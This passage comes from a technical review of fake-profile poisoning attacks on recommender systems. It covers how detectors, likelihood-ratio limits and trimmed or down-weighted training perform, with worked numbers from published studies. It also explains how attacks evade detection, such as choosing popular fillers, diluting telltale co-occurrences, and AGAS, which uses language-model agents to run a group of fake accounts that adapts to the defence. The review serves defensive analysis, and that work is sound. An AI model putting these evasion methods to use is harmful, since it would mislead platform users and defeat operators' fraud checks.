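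Steps 4 and 5 can reinforce each other. If a fake profile's ratings are hard to predict, the profile looks suspicious and loses influence on the model, which makes its ratings even harder to predict. In principle, the same could happen to a genuine user with unusual tastes. The labels limit this risk only to the extent that they include such users.

In tests on 32,393 Yelp users, GraphRfi reached a precision of 98.9 per cent and a recall of 99.2 per cent. Fakes made up 30 per cent of the users, and the detector trained on labels for 80 per cent of all users. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.47 per cent. At the same rates, the detector would flag 496 fakes and about 470 genuine users on the example service, for a precision of about 51 per cent.

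The labels came from Yelp's filter for fake reviews, and any user with at least one filtered review counted as fake. The test therefore measures how well GraphRfi reproduces the filter's decisions. It can't show whether GraphRfi would find fakes that the filter missed.

On a second data set, of Amazon film and TV reviews, GraphRfi had a precision of 96.7 per cent and a recall of 98.6 per cent, but the labels make this result much weaker. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues selected users whose reviews had received at least 20 votes. They labelled a user genuine if more than 70 per cent of the votes were "helpful", and fake if fewer than 30 per cent were. GraphRfi's input features include the share of helpful votes, so a rule that only checked whether this share was below 30 per cent would have got every label right. Readers also often find sincere reviews unhelpful, so many of the users labelled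 fake may have been genuine.

### Watching an item's vector

Shams and Leith start from the item instead of the account. In matrix factorisation, an attack succeeds by moving the target item's vector, so they measure the movement directly. They assume that the operator already trusts a first set of ratings for the item and receives later ratings in blocks. If the user vectors stay fixed, the shift that a new block causes is

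shift = A⁻¹X (I + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹ (y − Xᵀv)

Here v is the item's current vector, y lists the new ratings, the columns of the matrix X are the vectors of the accounts that gave them, and I is the identity matrix. The last bracket is the difference between the new ratings and the model's predictions, so a block of ratings that the model already predicts correctly causes no shift. The matrix A is the sum of the outer products of each earlier rater's vector with itself, plus the regularisation constant λ on the diagonal. A grows with every rating, which makes the item harder to move.

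The thriller attack from the first section left the item's average at 3.2, so a chart of averages would miss it, but the item's vector shows the change. Let (1, 1) represent thriller fans and (1, −1) everyone else. The first entry of the item's vector is then its general level, and the second is its special appeal to thriller fans, so the item starts at (3.2, 0). If we ignore λ, the formula moves it to about (3.18, 0.57), which raises the predicted rating to 3.75 for thriller fans and lowers it to 2.62 for the others.

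To decide whether a shift is suspicious, Shams and Leith divide users into groups with similar tastes and choose one group at random as a reference. They calculate the distance between the item's vector and the group's vector, and discard any block that would increase it by more than 0.07. In the thriller example, the distance for users who aren't thriller fans rises from 2.42 to 2.69, so the method would discard the block if they were the reference. But the attack would pass if the reference were the thriller fans, because their distance falls to 2.23. An operator could check every group instead, but would get more false alarms.

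Shams and Leith tested the method on two MovieLens data sets and a subset of Netflix ratings, with an attack size of 5 per cent. It detected every block of fake ratings in the average attacks and between 84 and 100 per cent of them in the random attacks. When attacks gave the target five stars, it could detect every fake block while wrongly discarding fewer than 10 per cent of genuine ones. When the fakes gave the target four stars and used popular fillers, detection on MovieLens 100K fell to 86 per cent for the average attack and 65 per cent for the random one.

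These tests needed no labelled fakes, but they gave the method the target item and at least 20 to 25 trustworthy ratings of it from every group of users. An operator who doesn't know the target has to watch the whole catalogue. If each of the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K received one block of genuine ratings, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would produce about 170 false alarms. For new items, Shams and Leith suggest getting the trusted ratings from critics or randomly chosen users.

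The method failed at attack sizes below 1 per cent, which would include the attack on the example service. Shams and Leith argue that such small attacks also move the target item too little to matter. This holds for the attacks they simulated, but an attack too small to detect could still do harm if the target is already just below the top ten in many users' lists, where a small rise would put it in the top ten.

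### Asking a language model

Unlike the detectors above, Li and colleagues' SemanticShield checks whether the items in an account's history make sense together. It passes the items' titles and descriptions to a language model, which judges whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. A history of gardening manuals, baby clothes and motorcycle parts might seem suspicious, but it could belong to a family sharing an account.

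Checking every account with a language model would take a lot of computation, so SemanticShield first uses two filters that take less. The first applies PCA to the accounts' histories and selects any account that is very similar to at least one other. The second selects accounts with a large share of unpopular items. The language model examines only the accounts that either filter selects, so it can't catch a fake that both filters miss.

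Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to rate how genuine each selected account looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Without special training, it found 93 per cent of the fakes on the film data at a false positive rate of 0.72 per cent. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. The model proposed several verdicts with reasons for each account and received rewards for correct verdicts, consistent reasoning and the right format. The penalty was larger for missing a fake than for accusing a genuine user. Companies with the preference Chichani described, who would rather tolerate a few attackers than lose customers, would probably want a larger penalty for accusing genuine users instead.

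The training data contained labelled fakes from all six attacks and an equal number of genuine users. In the tests, the detector did not receive the target or the number of fakes.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Genuine users flagged on the example service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 100% | 0.07% | 70 |
| News (MIND) | 99.4% | 0.24% | 240 |
| Amazon clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 510 |

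With 500 fakes on the example service, precision would range from 88 per cent at the film rates to 49 per cent at the clothing rates. The film figure is among the best for any detector described here, but it is based on only about four false alarms among 6,040 users. Each attack had only 60 fakes, so even a detector that caught all of them could have a true recall of about 95 per cent.

SemanticShield also found 97 to 100 per cent of the fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data, one of them GOAT. This is better evidence than the main results, because the detector could not have learnt these attacks' patterns directly. However, both attacks choose items for their effect on the recommender, regardless of whether the descriptions fit together. A history copied from a real person would give the language model much less reason to flag the profile.

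Li and colleagues also retrained the recommender after removing the accounts that SemanticShield flagged. On the film data, the overall hit rate at 50 was 34.7 per cent before the attacks, 34.3 per cent after them, and 34.5 per cent with the defence. Like other measures of overall quality, this hit rate is weak evidence of how far the defence pushed the target items back down.

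## Why can injected profiles pass as genuine users?

The detectors in the previous section mostly worked when fake profiles had a visible flaw, such as an odd choice of fillers, and mostly failed when the profiles copied real histories. A better detector may find a flaw that others miss, but the more closely fake profiles resemble genuine ones, the less any detector can achieve.

### The likelihood ratio

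The evidence that a profile provides is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this profile if the account is fake / probability of this profile if the account is genuine

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of statistical tests, a detector that flags the accounts with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest recall possible with the same data at a given false positive rate. In *Statistical Attack Detection*, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009) applied this theory to fake profiles.

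The example service has 200 genuine accounts for every fake one. A profile must therefore be more than 200 times as probable for a fake account as for a genuine one before the account is more likely to be fake than not. For all flagged accounts together,

genuine users flagged per fake caught = 200 × false positive rate / recall

If no profile has a likelihood ratio above 10, recall can't exceed 10 times the false positive rate, so the service will flag at least 20 genuine users for each fake profile it catches.

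The next table shows how quickly this problem grows as fake and genuine accounts become more alike. We assume that the detector gives each account one score, and that the two groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread but different averages. The detector must catch 450 of the 500 fakes.

| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | AUC | Genuine users flagged | Genuine users flagged per fake caught |
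| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.998 | 330 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4,300 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 23,600 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 61,100 | 136 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 90,000 | 200 |

To calculate the likelihood ratio, the operator must know both probabilities. It can estimate the probability for genuine accounts from its own data, although that data may already contain fakes. The probability for fake accounts depends on the attacker, who can change it at any time, so the best test for one attack may be useless for the next.

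### Fillers from popular items

Suppose the most popular fifth of films gets 65 per cent of genuine ratings, and a fake profile has 30 fillers chosen at random from the whole catalogue. About six fillers will be popular films and 24 will not. If we treat the choices as independent, each popular filler multiplies the likelihood ratio of fake to genuine by 0.20/0.65 = 0.31, and each of the others multiplies it by 0.80/0.35 = 2.3. The product is about 350,000, which means this mix of films is about 350,000 times as likely in such a fake profile as in a genuine one. That is very strong evidence that the account is fake.

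If all 30 fillers are popular films, the same test gives a ratio of almost zero, and the fake ranks among the least suspicious accounts. The operator could instead look for accounts that rate only popular films. But if 5 per cent of genuine users also do this, the feature has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.05 = 20, and the service would flag 5,000 genuine users along with the 500 fakes.

PCA, which flags accounts that don't follow the main patterns in the data, fails for a similar reason. Hurley and colleagues showed that an average attack can evade it by choosing fillers from the most popular items, because the fake profiles then match the majority's tastes. This explains why, in Shams and Leith's tests, PCA missed every fake profile whose fillers were the most popular items.

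### Why a fake profile has to differ somewhere

If the ratings in fake profiles followed exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, the target item would appear in those profiles no more often than in real users' histories, and adding the profiles would not promote it on average. The ratings injected in an effective push attack must therefore differ from genuine ones in some way.

Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 genuine users have rated the target, and all 500 fakes rate it. A fake user is then 500 times as likely as a genuine one to have rated the target (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.002). An operator who knew the target could flag all 700 of its raters, of whom 500 would be fake, a precision of 71 per cent. But without knowing the target, the operator sees only an item with 700 raters, which is not unusual in a catalogue where popularity varies widely.

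The attacker can reduce the difference further by having only 100 of the fakes rate the target. This lowers the likelihood ratio to 100 but also weakens the push. The defender needs to know how much effect an attacker must give up for a given amount of concealment.

*IndirectAD* measured this for an attack that pairs the target with a second item that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The telltale sign is that the two items appear together in the fake profiles. In a test on Amazon book data with 21,965 users, the attack used ten fake accounts, about 0.05 per cent of all users. The paper gives the share as 0.1 per cent because it counts only half of the users. A simple detector scored each account by how often the pairs of items in its history occurred together in the whole data set.

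| Share of fakes containing both items | Target's hit rate at 20 | Detector's AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

Going from 100 to 30 per cent cut the attack's hit rate by 45 per cent and brought the AUC closer to chance. The attacker hardly needed this concealment, however, because at an AUC of 0.72, with normally distributed scores, an operator has to flag about two thirds of genuine users to catch 90 per cent of the fakes. The differences in AUC are also uncertain, because an AUC estimated from ten fakes has a standard error of roughly 0.09.

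With only five fake accounts, concealment did not clearly weaken the attack. All three diluted versions had slightly higher hit rates than the original and lower AUCs. Adding accounts also helped the attacker more than dilution hurt, as the original version's hit rate rose from 0.19 per cent with five accounts to 0.74 per cent with ten.

*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) compares several programs for generating fake ratings on MovieLens 100K. In one comparison, changing the program's generator reduced the recall of Catch the Black Sheep, a detector that spreads suspicion from account to account, from 53 to 29 per cent. It also reduced the target's hit rate at 5 from 22 to 13 per cent, so the attack lost about two fifths of its effect. But the same change to an older program reduced recall from 38 to 29 per cent while raising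 the hit rate from 9 to 16 per cent. The older program's original profiles evidently had flaws that made them both easier to detect and less effective.

Attackers therefore face a trade-off only once they have removed such flaws. Even then, the evidence only modestly favours the defender. A detector that forces attackers to give up two fifths of their effect is useful even if it catches nobody, but attackers can compensate by adding more accounts. How much the detector helps depends on what each extra account costs, which none of these tests measured.

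### How visible are recent attacks?

Two attacks from 2026 also come with evidence on detection. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* shapes fake profiles to work against recommenders whose design the attacker doesn't know. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, in which language model agents run a group of fake accounts. The table compares them with the two attacks above.

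| Attack | Data | Fake accounts | Detection result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *IndirectAD* | Amazon books | 10 (0.05%) | AUC of 0.72 for item pairs |
| Wang and Du | MovieLens 100K | 50 (5.3%) | Recall of 18 to 20% for Catch the Black Sheep; AUC of 0.26 to 0.30 for an outlier detector |
| *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | MovieLens-1M | 60 (1%) | PCA filtering undid about 6 to 26% of the rise in hit rate |
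| AGAS | Five data sets | About half of the test accounts, judging by the scores | Recall of 26 to 35% and precision of 32 to 38% for five detectors |

These figures come from different detectors and data sets, so they don't show which attack is hardest to detect. All four papers also propose the attack they test, which creates an incentive to choose detectors that do badly.

In their main experiment, Wang and Du attacked recommenders that use both ratings and side features, which are personal details such as age, gender and occupation. A fake account with ratings but no plausible personal details would stand out on such a service. Wang and Du sampled their fake accounts' details from real users and generated ratings to match those details. On the most successful of five targets, the attack raised the hit rate at 5 from zero to between 52 and 61 per cent.

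Catch the Black Sheep detected few of these fakes. In one of its results, precision was 16.3 per cent and recall was 17.8 per cent, which is consistent with eight fakes among 49 flagged accounts. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 4, meaning that it flagged fakes at about four times the rate of genuine users. On the example service, it would flag about 50 genuine users for every fake it caught.

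The outlier detector also used the personal details, yet its AUC was far below 0.5. A randomly chosen genuine account would look more unusual than a randomly chosen fake one at least 70 per cent of the time. Real people's tastes vary widely, and a program that imitates them may produce profiles that are too typical. An operator could flag the most typical accounts instead, which would give an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74. That is close to the fourth row of the table of gaps, where the service flags 136 genuine users for each fake it catches. An attacker who noticed this could make the profiles more varied.

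The attack failed when Wang and Du removed the personal details and used the same ratings against recommenders that rely on ratings alone. Against recommenders that do use personal details, its hit rate ranged from 0.5 to 57 per cent. An attack that has to match more kinds of data may therefore work against fewer recommenders. Age and occupation are weak obstacles because attackers can enter whatever they like when signing up, whereas a separate device or payment card for each account costs money.

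*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* strengthens five existing attacks and tests three of them against defences. Under one of these three, the BPR recommender put the target item in the top ten for 1.81 per cent of users, or 1.62 per cent after PCA filtering. Percentages elsewhere in the paper imply a hit rate of about 1.1 per cent without an attack, so the filter undid roughly a quarter of the rise. That was PCA's best result against the strengthened attacks on two recommenders. In its worst, it undid about 6 per cent of the rise. PCA did better when the attack aimed at only one gender, undoing between 13 and 43 per cent of the increase on the paper's measure for such attacks, perhaps because an attack on part of the audience needs a more distinctive set of profiles.

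The paper also plots the 60 fake profiles among 1,000 real users. Fakes from the original attack form tight clusters, while those from the strengthened version are scattered among the real users. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so profiles that overlap in it may be easy to separate in the full data. Still, the strengthened attack was both more effective and less clustered, which suggests that the original had flaws like those of Wang and Du's older program.

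### A group that reacts to the defence

Unlike the other attacks, AGAS changes its behaviour during the campaign. A coordinating agent checks the recommendations its accounts receive for signs that the platform is ignoring their ratings. If it finds such signs, the group slows down or uses different accounts. Some accounts promote the target, others only rate ordinary items, and some stay inactive, so a defender who examines accounts one by one sees a mixture of histories, many with little or no promotion. If the defender visibly discarded suspicious ratings, the attacker would also learn which accounts to replace.

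Nguyen and colleagues report that the AGAS attack raised the hit rate at 10 for unpopular target items on MovieLens 100K from 0.18 to 4.0 per cent against a matrix factorisation model. The best of the earlier attacks they tested reached 1.4 per cent. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.29 to 0.35 against AGAS, compared with 0.67 to 0.93 against three earlier attacks.

On MovieLens 100K, a classifier based on profile statistics had an accuracy of 38.5 per cent, a recall of 34.5 per cent and a precision of 36 per cent. If these terms have their usual meanings, about 48 per cent of the test accounts must have been fake, and the classifier flagged 58 per cent of genuine users but only 34.5 per cent of fakes. Its scores for PoisonRec, an attack from 2020, imply that 35 per cent of the accounts were fake, so the tests of the two attacks don't seem to have used the same mix of accounts. Both shares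 of fake accounts are also far above the 0.5 to 3 per cent that the paper uses when it varies the size of the attack.

All five detectors did worse than chance against AGAS on all five data sets, whereas a detector that cannot tell fake accounts from genuine ones should perform at about chance. Reversing every verdict would have raised their accuracy to between 60 and 67 per cent. The fake accounts may have looked more typical than genuine users, as Wang and Du's did, or the test may have been flawed. The detectors failed, but this doesn't show that AGAS profiles are close to the limit set by the likelihood ratio, because a consistently wrong detector is still picking up a difference between the groups.

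AGAS also needs feedback, which a platform can delay. Its campaigns lasted up to 18 rounds, which took about 24 minutes in the offline tests. If each round had to wait for weekly retraining, a full campaign would take about four months. This would give the operator more time to investigate, although a slow attack is harder to detect from the timing of its ratings.

### Fakes that carry a genuine label

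GraphRfi, the recommender with a built-in detector, scored highly on Yelp when it was trained on labeled data. Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, showed that poisoning attacks can still succeed against it. They attribute this to its supervised detector, which needs clean labels that are hard to get in practice. An operator who labels every unconfirmed account as genuine trains the detector to accept new fakes.

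Suppose investigators on the example service have confirmed 100 of the 500 fakes and labelled everyone else genuine. If the confirmed fakes are a random sample of all fakes, a classifier trained on these labels learns

probability of a "fake" label = probability that the account is fake × share of fakes that investigators have confirmed

An account that is 90 per cent likely to be fake then gets a score of only 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent. GraphRfi weights each account's ratings by the probability that the account is genuine, so this account's ratings would get a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.10.

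The operator could correct the score by dividing it by 0.2, the share of fakes it has confirmed, but to calculate that share it would have to know the total number of fakes. The confirmed fakes are also unlikely to be a random sample, because investigators find crude attacks first. If they have confirmed none of the accounts in a new attack, the share for that attack is zero, and the classifier learns that the attack's profiles are genuine. Training the classifier for longer only makes it fit the wrong labels more closely.

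Lai and colleagues' own defence, PDR, explicitly allows for uncertainty in the labels. This helps because no amount of evidence could change a "genuine" label that the operator treated as certain. On the example service, an unconfirmed account starts with odds of about 1 to 200 of being fake. If its behaviour is 1,000 times as likely to come from a fake account as from a genuine one, the odds become 1,000 to 200, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83 per cent.

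Lai and colleagues report that PDR did better under attack than the defences they compared it with. However, allowing for wrong labels helps only when a profile's behaviour is evidence against its label. A fake profile with a likelihood ratio of 1 keeps its original odds of 1 to 200. The system may also revise the correct labels of genuine users with unusual tastes.

### The case that concealed attacks can be found

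In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues report the best results against attacks designed to be inconspicuous. Their detector, STOP, targets attacks that use few accounts, short histories and ratings that resemble those of ordinary users.

1. Describe each account by features such as its activity, its average rating and how far its ratings deviate from each item's usual distribution. Link accounts that have rated enough of the same items.
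2. Remove genuine users who have little connection with potential attackers, so that fakes make up a larger share of the accounts that remain.
3. Discard links that probably arose by chance. Separate the rest into "static" links, which reflect ordinary behaviour that a fake can imitate, and "dynamic" ones, which reflect the push on the target.
4. Use two concentric spheres to mark out the region where normal accounts lie, and flag accounts outside it. In principle, an account can then look suspicious because it is too close to the centre as well as too far from it.

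The researchers tested STOP on MovieLens-1M and on data from the review sites FilmTrust and Douban. They used seven attack methods, including AIA and AUSH from the RecAD benchmark, with attack sizes of 0.35 to 1.65 per cent and 20 to 50 ratings per fake account. With one exception, average recall was at least 97 per cent. The false positive rate never exceeded 1 per cent and was often 0.000, which after rounding means at most about 0.05 per cent. At 0.05 per cent, the example service would have only 50 false alarms, and precision would be 91 per cent if STOP also caught all 500 fakes. GAD, a detector based on a graph neural network, often found just as many fakes but flagged up to 8.8 per cent of genuine users.

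These results support optimism about the whole problem. STOP almost perfectly separated genuine profiles from those injected by some attacks that older detectors failed against in the tests. The injected profiles must therefore have had high likelihood ratios, and the older detectors failed because they measured the wrong things. Other attacks that seem undetectable today may have similar flaws.

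The exception was an AIA attack with six fake accounts on FilmTrust, where recall was 71 per cent. Feng and colleagues then used the Douban data to look for the point at which STOP fails. With six fakes, it missed every AIA profile but found all the fakes from the other attacks. With three, it also missed every profile from the random and bandwagon attacks and from CLeaR, a 2024 attack. They suggest that so few accounts don't form a pattern STOP can recognise.

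They argue that such small attacks can't do substantial damage, because the recommender's hit rate at 50 barely changed. But that figure fell as the attack grew, from 78.8 per cent without an attack to 76.8 per cent with the largest AIA attack in this test. A push attack should raise its target's hit rate, so the figure apparently measures overall recommendation quality, which can stay almost the same while a target gains a great deal. In *IndirectAD*, ten fake accounts raised the target's hit rate at 20 within a group of similar users from zero to 1.1 per cent.

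STOP also depends on settings that are hard to choose without knowing which accounts are fake. One is the threshold that separates static from dynamic links, which Feng and colleagues set to 0.5. In a test on MovieLens-1M, recall was about 83 per cent when the threshold was 0.45 or lower and zero when it was above 0.5. They acknowledge that the second step relies too heavily on prior knowledge of what abnormal data look like, and that their supposedly clean data may already contain fakes.

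Feng and colleagues also ran STOP on unlabelled data from Amazon books, Amazon films and television, the review site Dianping and the shop JD, using a million ratings from each. It flagged 10 or 11 users in each data set, and such similar numbers may reflect the settings more than the actual amount of fraud. One JD user wrote a review consisting of "Sure" six times and padded others with punctuation, which looks suspicious. The evidence was weaker for an Amazon user who gave 14 of 22 books full marks, often with a short generic comment, and gave one book a low rating with the comment "Wish for a better ending", because many genuine readers do the same. Feng and colleagues say that such signs can have innocent explanations, and that a final judgement would require platform logs and other evidence.

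None of the attackers in these tests knew about STOP or adapted to it. Feng and colleagues also left coordinated attacks and attacks with several targets to future work, so their results don't cover a group like the one in AGAS.

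## How are rating matrices cleansed and models retrained on what remains?

A suspicion score has no effect on anyone's recommendations until the operator acts on it. The usual response is cleansing, which means removing or down-weighting suspected records before training. The ratings that remain form the filtered matrix. The work has five steps:

1. Give every account, rating or item a suspicion score.
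2. Choose the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious.
3. Decide whether to remove whole accounts, single ratings or items.
4. Retrain the model on the filtered matrix.
5. Check whether the attack's effect has gone and what the deletions have cost genuine users.

The formula for training hardly changes. Each known rating gets a weight w, and the model minimises

sum over all known ratings of w × (actual rating − user vector · item vector)² + λ × (squared lengths of the vectors)

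The hard part is choosing each rating's weight. A rating with weight 1 counts in full, one with weight 0 is ignored, and one with a weight in between is down-weighted.

### Where to set the threshold

An operator can accept more false alarms when filtering training data than when banning people. The example service's detector flags 450 fakes and 1,000 genuine users. Closing all 1,450 accounts would be indefensible, but leaving them out of training cuts the attack size from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent and removes 1 per cent of genuine users from the training data. Those users can still get recommendations, because once the item vectors are fixed, the operator can calculate a vector for any account from its own ratings without affecting anyone else's recommendations.

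In principle, the operator should leave an account out if

probability that it is fake × harm of keeping a fake > probability that it is genuine × harm of dropping a genuine user

If keeping a fake profile does 20 times as much harm as dropping a genuine user, the threshold for removing a profile is a 1/21 probability that it is fake, or about 5 per cent. However, few detectors produce scores that are reliable probabilities, and the harm from one fake depends on how many others remain.

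Many methods therefore remove a fixed share of the data. *Recommending under Threat of Manipulation* (2013), an anonymous and unreviewed student paper, shows how much the best share depends on the attack. It simulated average attacks on four randomly chosen films in MovieLens-1M. For each user and each film, the recommender ignored a fixed share of the ratings, choosing those that fitted the model worst. The table shows how many stars each attack added to the target film's predicted rating. The last row gives the mean absolute error on genuine ratings.

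| Attack size | No trimming | 20% trimmed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 4% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 6% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Error | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Trimming half of the ratings worked best against the two smaller attacks, but trimming 20 or 30 per cent worked best against the larger ones. The paper suggests that a large enough group of fake users may be mistaken for the real ones. That is plausible, because a 10 per cent attack adds 604 fake users, while the average film in the data has only about 250 ratings. Genuine raters of such a film are outnumbered, so they look like outliers. With only four target films, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

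Since the operator doesn't know the attack size, the paper treats the choice of how much to trim as a game against the attacker. The operator's best strategy would be to switch at random between trimming 20 and 50 per cent if they cared only about limiting manipulation, or to alternate between 20 per cent and no trimming if they cared mainly about accuracy.

### Accounts, ratings or items

In the table of film ratings at the start, User 4 is a fake account that promotes Film E. If the operator deletes User 4's whole row, Film E's average falls from 3.3 to 2.5, and Film D is left with one rating, from User 2. If the operator mistakenly deletes User 2 instead, Film D's only remaining rating comes from the fake account.

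Deleting whole accounts also removes the filler ratings, which determine the audience that the target item moves towards. Deleting single ratings preserves more data, but the operator has to know which ones matter. Yu, Sun and Zhang (2019), in *A Robust Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization Model for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, try to find them like this:

1. Split the accounts into two groups by the average popularity of the items they rated, and treat one group as suspicious.
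2. Among the unpopular items, pick the one that the suspicious group rated most often. This is the presumed target.
3. Ignore the presumed target's ratings from suspicious accounts that gave it the top mark, and keep everything else those accounts rated.

On MovieLens 100K and a sample of Netflix ratings, this method found every fake with no false alarms, at attack sizes from 2 to 10 per cent. But each test attack had one target, chosen from the unpopular items, which is the kind of attack the method is designed to detect. It would miss most of an attack with several targets. It also flags a target even when there is no attack, although such a false alarm would remove only some of one item's top ratings.

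Removing an entire item protects users from it, but the seller may have had nothing to do with the attack. If a platform did this routinely, attackers could also get a competitor's product removed by promoting it with fake ratings that are easy to detect.

### Trimmed training

Trimmed training needs no separate detector. It chooses the model and the retained accounts together, so that their summed loss is as small as possible:

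minimise, over all vectors and all sets S of h accounts, the sum of the losses of the accounts in S

An account's loss is its squared prediction error, and h is the number of accounts to keep. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between fitting and selecting:

1. Start with a guess at S, such as a random set.
2. Fit the model to the accounts in S.
3. Calculate the loss of every account, including those outside S.
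4. Replace S with the h accounts that have the smallest losses.
5. Repeat from step 2 until S stops changing.

If each fit finds the best vectors for its set, the summed loss never rises from one round to the next, so the process eventually stops. However, it may stop at a poor set that no single round can improve, and where it stops depends on the initial guess.

The idea comes from a statistical method called least trimmed squares. *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization* (Cheng and Hurley, 2010) applies it to recommenders by dropping the individual ratings with the largest errors instead of whole accounts. The paper reports that this method was more accurate and more robust than earlier robust recommenders. It also beat M-estimators, which give large errors less weight without dropping them.

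Yu and colleagues later reran both methods with less encouraging results. Under average attacks on MovieLens 100K with filler ratings for 3 per cent of the films, the target's predicted rating rose by 0.86 to 1.19 stars with trimming and by 0.80 to 1.16 with the M-estimator. On the Netflix sample, trimming did slightly better, with a rise of 0.95 to 1.19 stars compared with 0.95 to 1.25 for the M-estimator. Neither method provided much protection, since the rise was about one star on a five-point scale. However, Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they don't state what share of the ratings they trimmed.

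Hidano and Kiyomoto trim both accounts and items. They reason that fake accounts behave differently from real users, so the model fits them badly, and that the items the fakes rate also become harder to fit. The table gives the recall from their tests on MovieLens-1M, with filler size as a share of all films. In the obfuscated attack, all fillers are popular films.

| Attack size / filler size | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Obfuscated |
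| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 10% | 89% | 88% | 79% | 83% |
| 10% / 5% | 76% | 76% | 32% | 33% |
| 10% / 10% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| 10% / 20% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

PCA, which Hidano and Kiyomoto used for comparison, found none of the fakes in the first row's random and obfuscated attacks. They describe their own method as needing no prior knowledge, but they gave it two numbers an operator would not have. They set it to keep exactly as many accounts as there were genuine users and to trim exactly as many items as the attack had used.

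When the method trims as many accounts as there are fakes, it removes one genuine user for every fake it misses. In the bandwagon attack in the second row, it trimmed 604 accounts, of which about 192 were fake and 412 genuine. An operator who guessed what share of accounts to trim could do worse. Trimming 5 per cent of the example service's accounts would remove 5,025, at least 4,525 of them genuine.

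The high recall may also be partly due to the length of the fake profiles. The method adds up the squared errors of all an account's ratings, so accounts with many ratings tend to have large losses even if the model predicts each rating fairly well. The average user in MovieLens-1M has rated about 166 films, while a fake profile has nearly 800 ratings at a filler size of 20 per cent and about 200 at 5 per cent. Recall is also lower for the shorter profiles. Using the average error per rating would remove this bias but make short fake profiles harder to detect, because the 32-number vector used in this experiment can fit 20 ratings almost perfectly.

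Hidano and Kiyomoto report only how many fakes the method removed. They don't measure how far the target fell in users' lists or how much recommendation quality suffered.

### When the model judges its own training data

Trimmed training relies on fakes having large losses, but the model calculating those losses may have learnt from the fakes. Suppose a model trained on six accounts gives the four genuine users losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.9 and the two fakes losses of 0.3 and 0.7. The user with a loss of 1.9 has unusual taste. Dropping the two accounts with the largest losses removes this user and one fake, and leaves the other fake in the data.

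| Accounts dropped | Genuine users left | Fakes left | Fakes as a share of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

No setting removes both fakes and keeps any genuine user. Dropping only one account leaves the fakes with a larger share of the data. Dropping two, the correct number, also fails because the four accounts left have a summed loss of 1.8, whereas the four genuine users have 3.4, so the formula selects the wrong set. Retraining may then entrench the mistake, because the model fits the remaining fake more closely and is no longer influenced by the unusual user, whose loss will probably be even larger in the next round.

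Nojavan, Moon and Ahn (2026), in *A Nonconvex Framework for Joint Sparse Sample Weighting and Parameter Estimation*, show that trimming can make errors much worse. They tested it in ordinary regression, where they could control the amount of false data, and always trimmed 25 per cent of the points. In one setting with 20 per cent false data, trimming cut the mean squared error from 2.50 to 1.10. With 40 per cent, it removed only 3 per cent of the false points and raised the error from 4.69 to 9.26. The fitted line had evidently followed the false data, so genuine points looked like the outliers. Their own method, which learns a weight for each point, also did worse than no defence in that case, with an error of 8.83.

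Fake accounts are unlikely to make up 40 per cent of a large service's users, but they can easily make up that share of one item's raters. In the earlier example, 500 of the target's 700 raters were fake. In that case, trimming each item's ratings separately would tend to remove the genuine ratings.

### Down-weighting instead of deleting

Down-weighting flagged accounts instead of removing them reduces the harm from false alarms but leaves the attacker more influence. If the example service gives each of its 1,450 flagged accounts a weight of 0.1, the 1,000 genuine users among them count as much as 100 ordinary accounts instead of none. The fakes count as much as 95 accounts (450 × 0.1, plus the 50 that the detector missed) instead of 50.

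It can also backfire when the weights are based on the model's own errors. Suppose an account gets a weight of 1 if its loss is at most 0.5, and otherwise 0.5 divided by its loss. Of the six accounts above, the unusual user gets a weight of 0.26, while the two fakes get 1 and 0.71. The fakes' share of the total weight rises from 33 to 36 per cent.

*Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) reduces the effect of clicks that don't reflect real interest. Such clicks have larger losses early in training, so one version of the method drops high-loss clicks by setting their loss to zero, and the other gives them smaller weights. Clicks from a coordinated attack may not have these larger early losses, because many fake accounts clicking on the same item form a consistent pattern that a model can learn quickly.

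Nojavan and colleagues let the algorithm learn the weights together with the model. Without a further condition, it could minimise the loss by setting every weight to zero, so the formula includes a penalty for weights that differ from 1. In the simplest version, a rating contributes

w × loss + γ × |w − 1|

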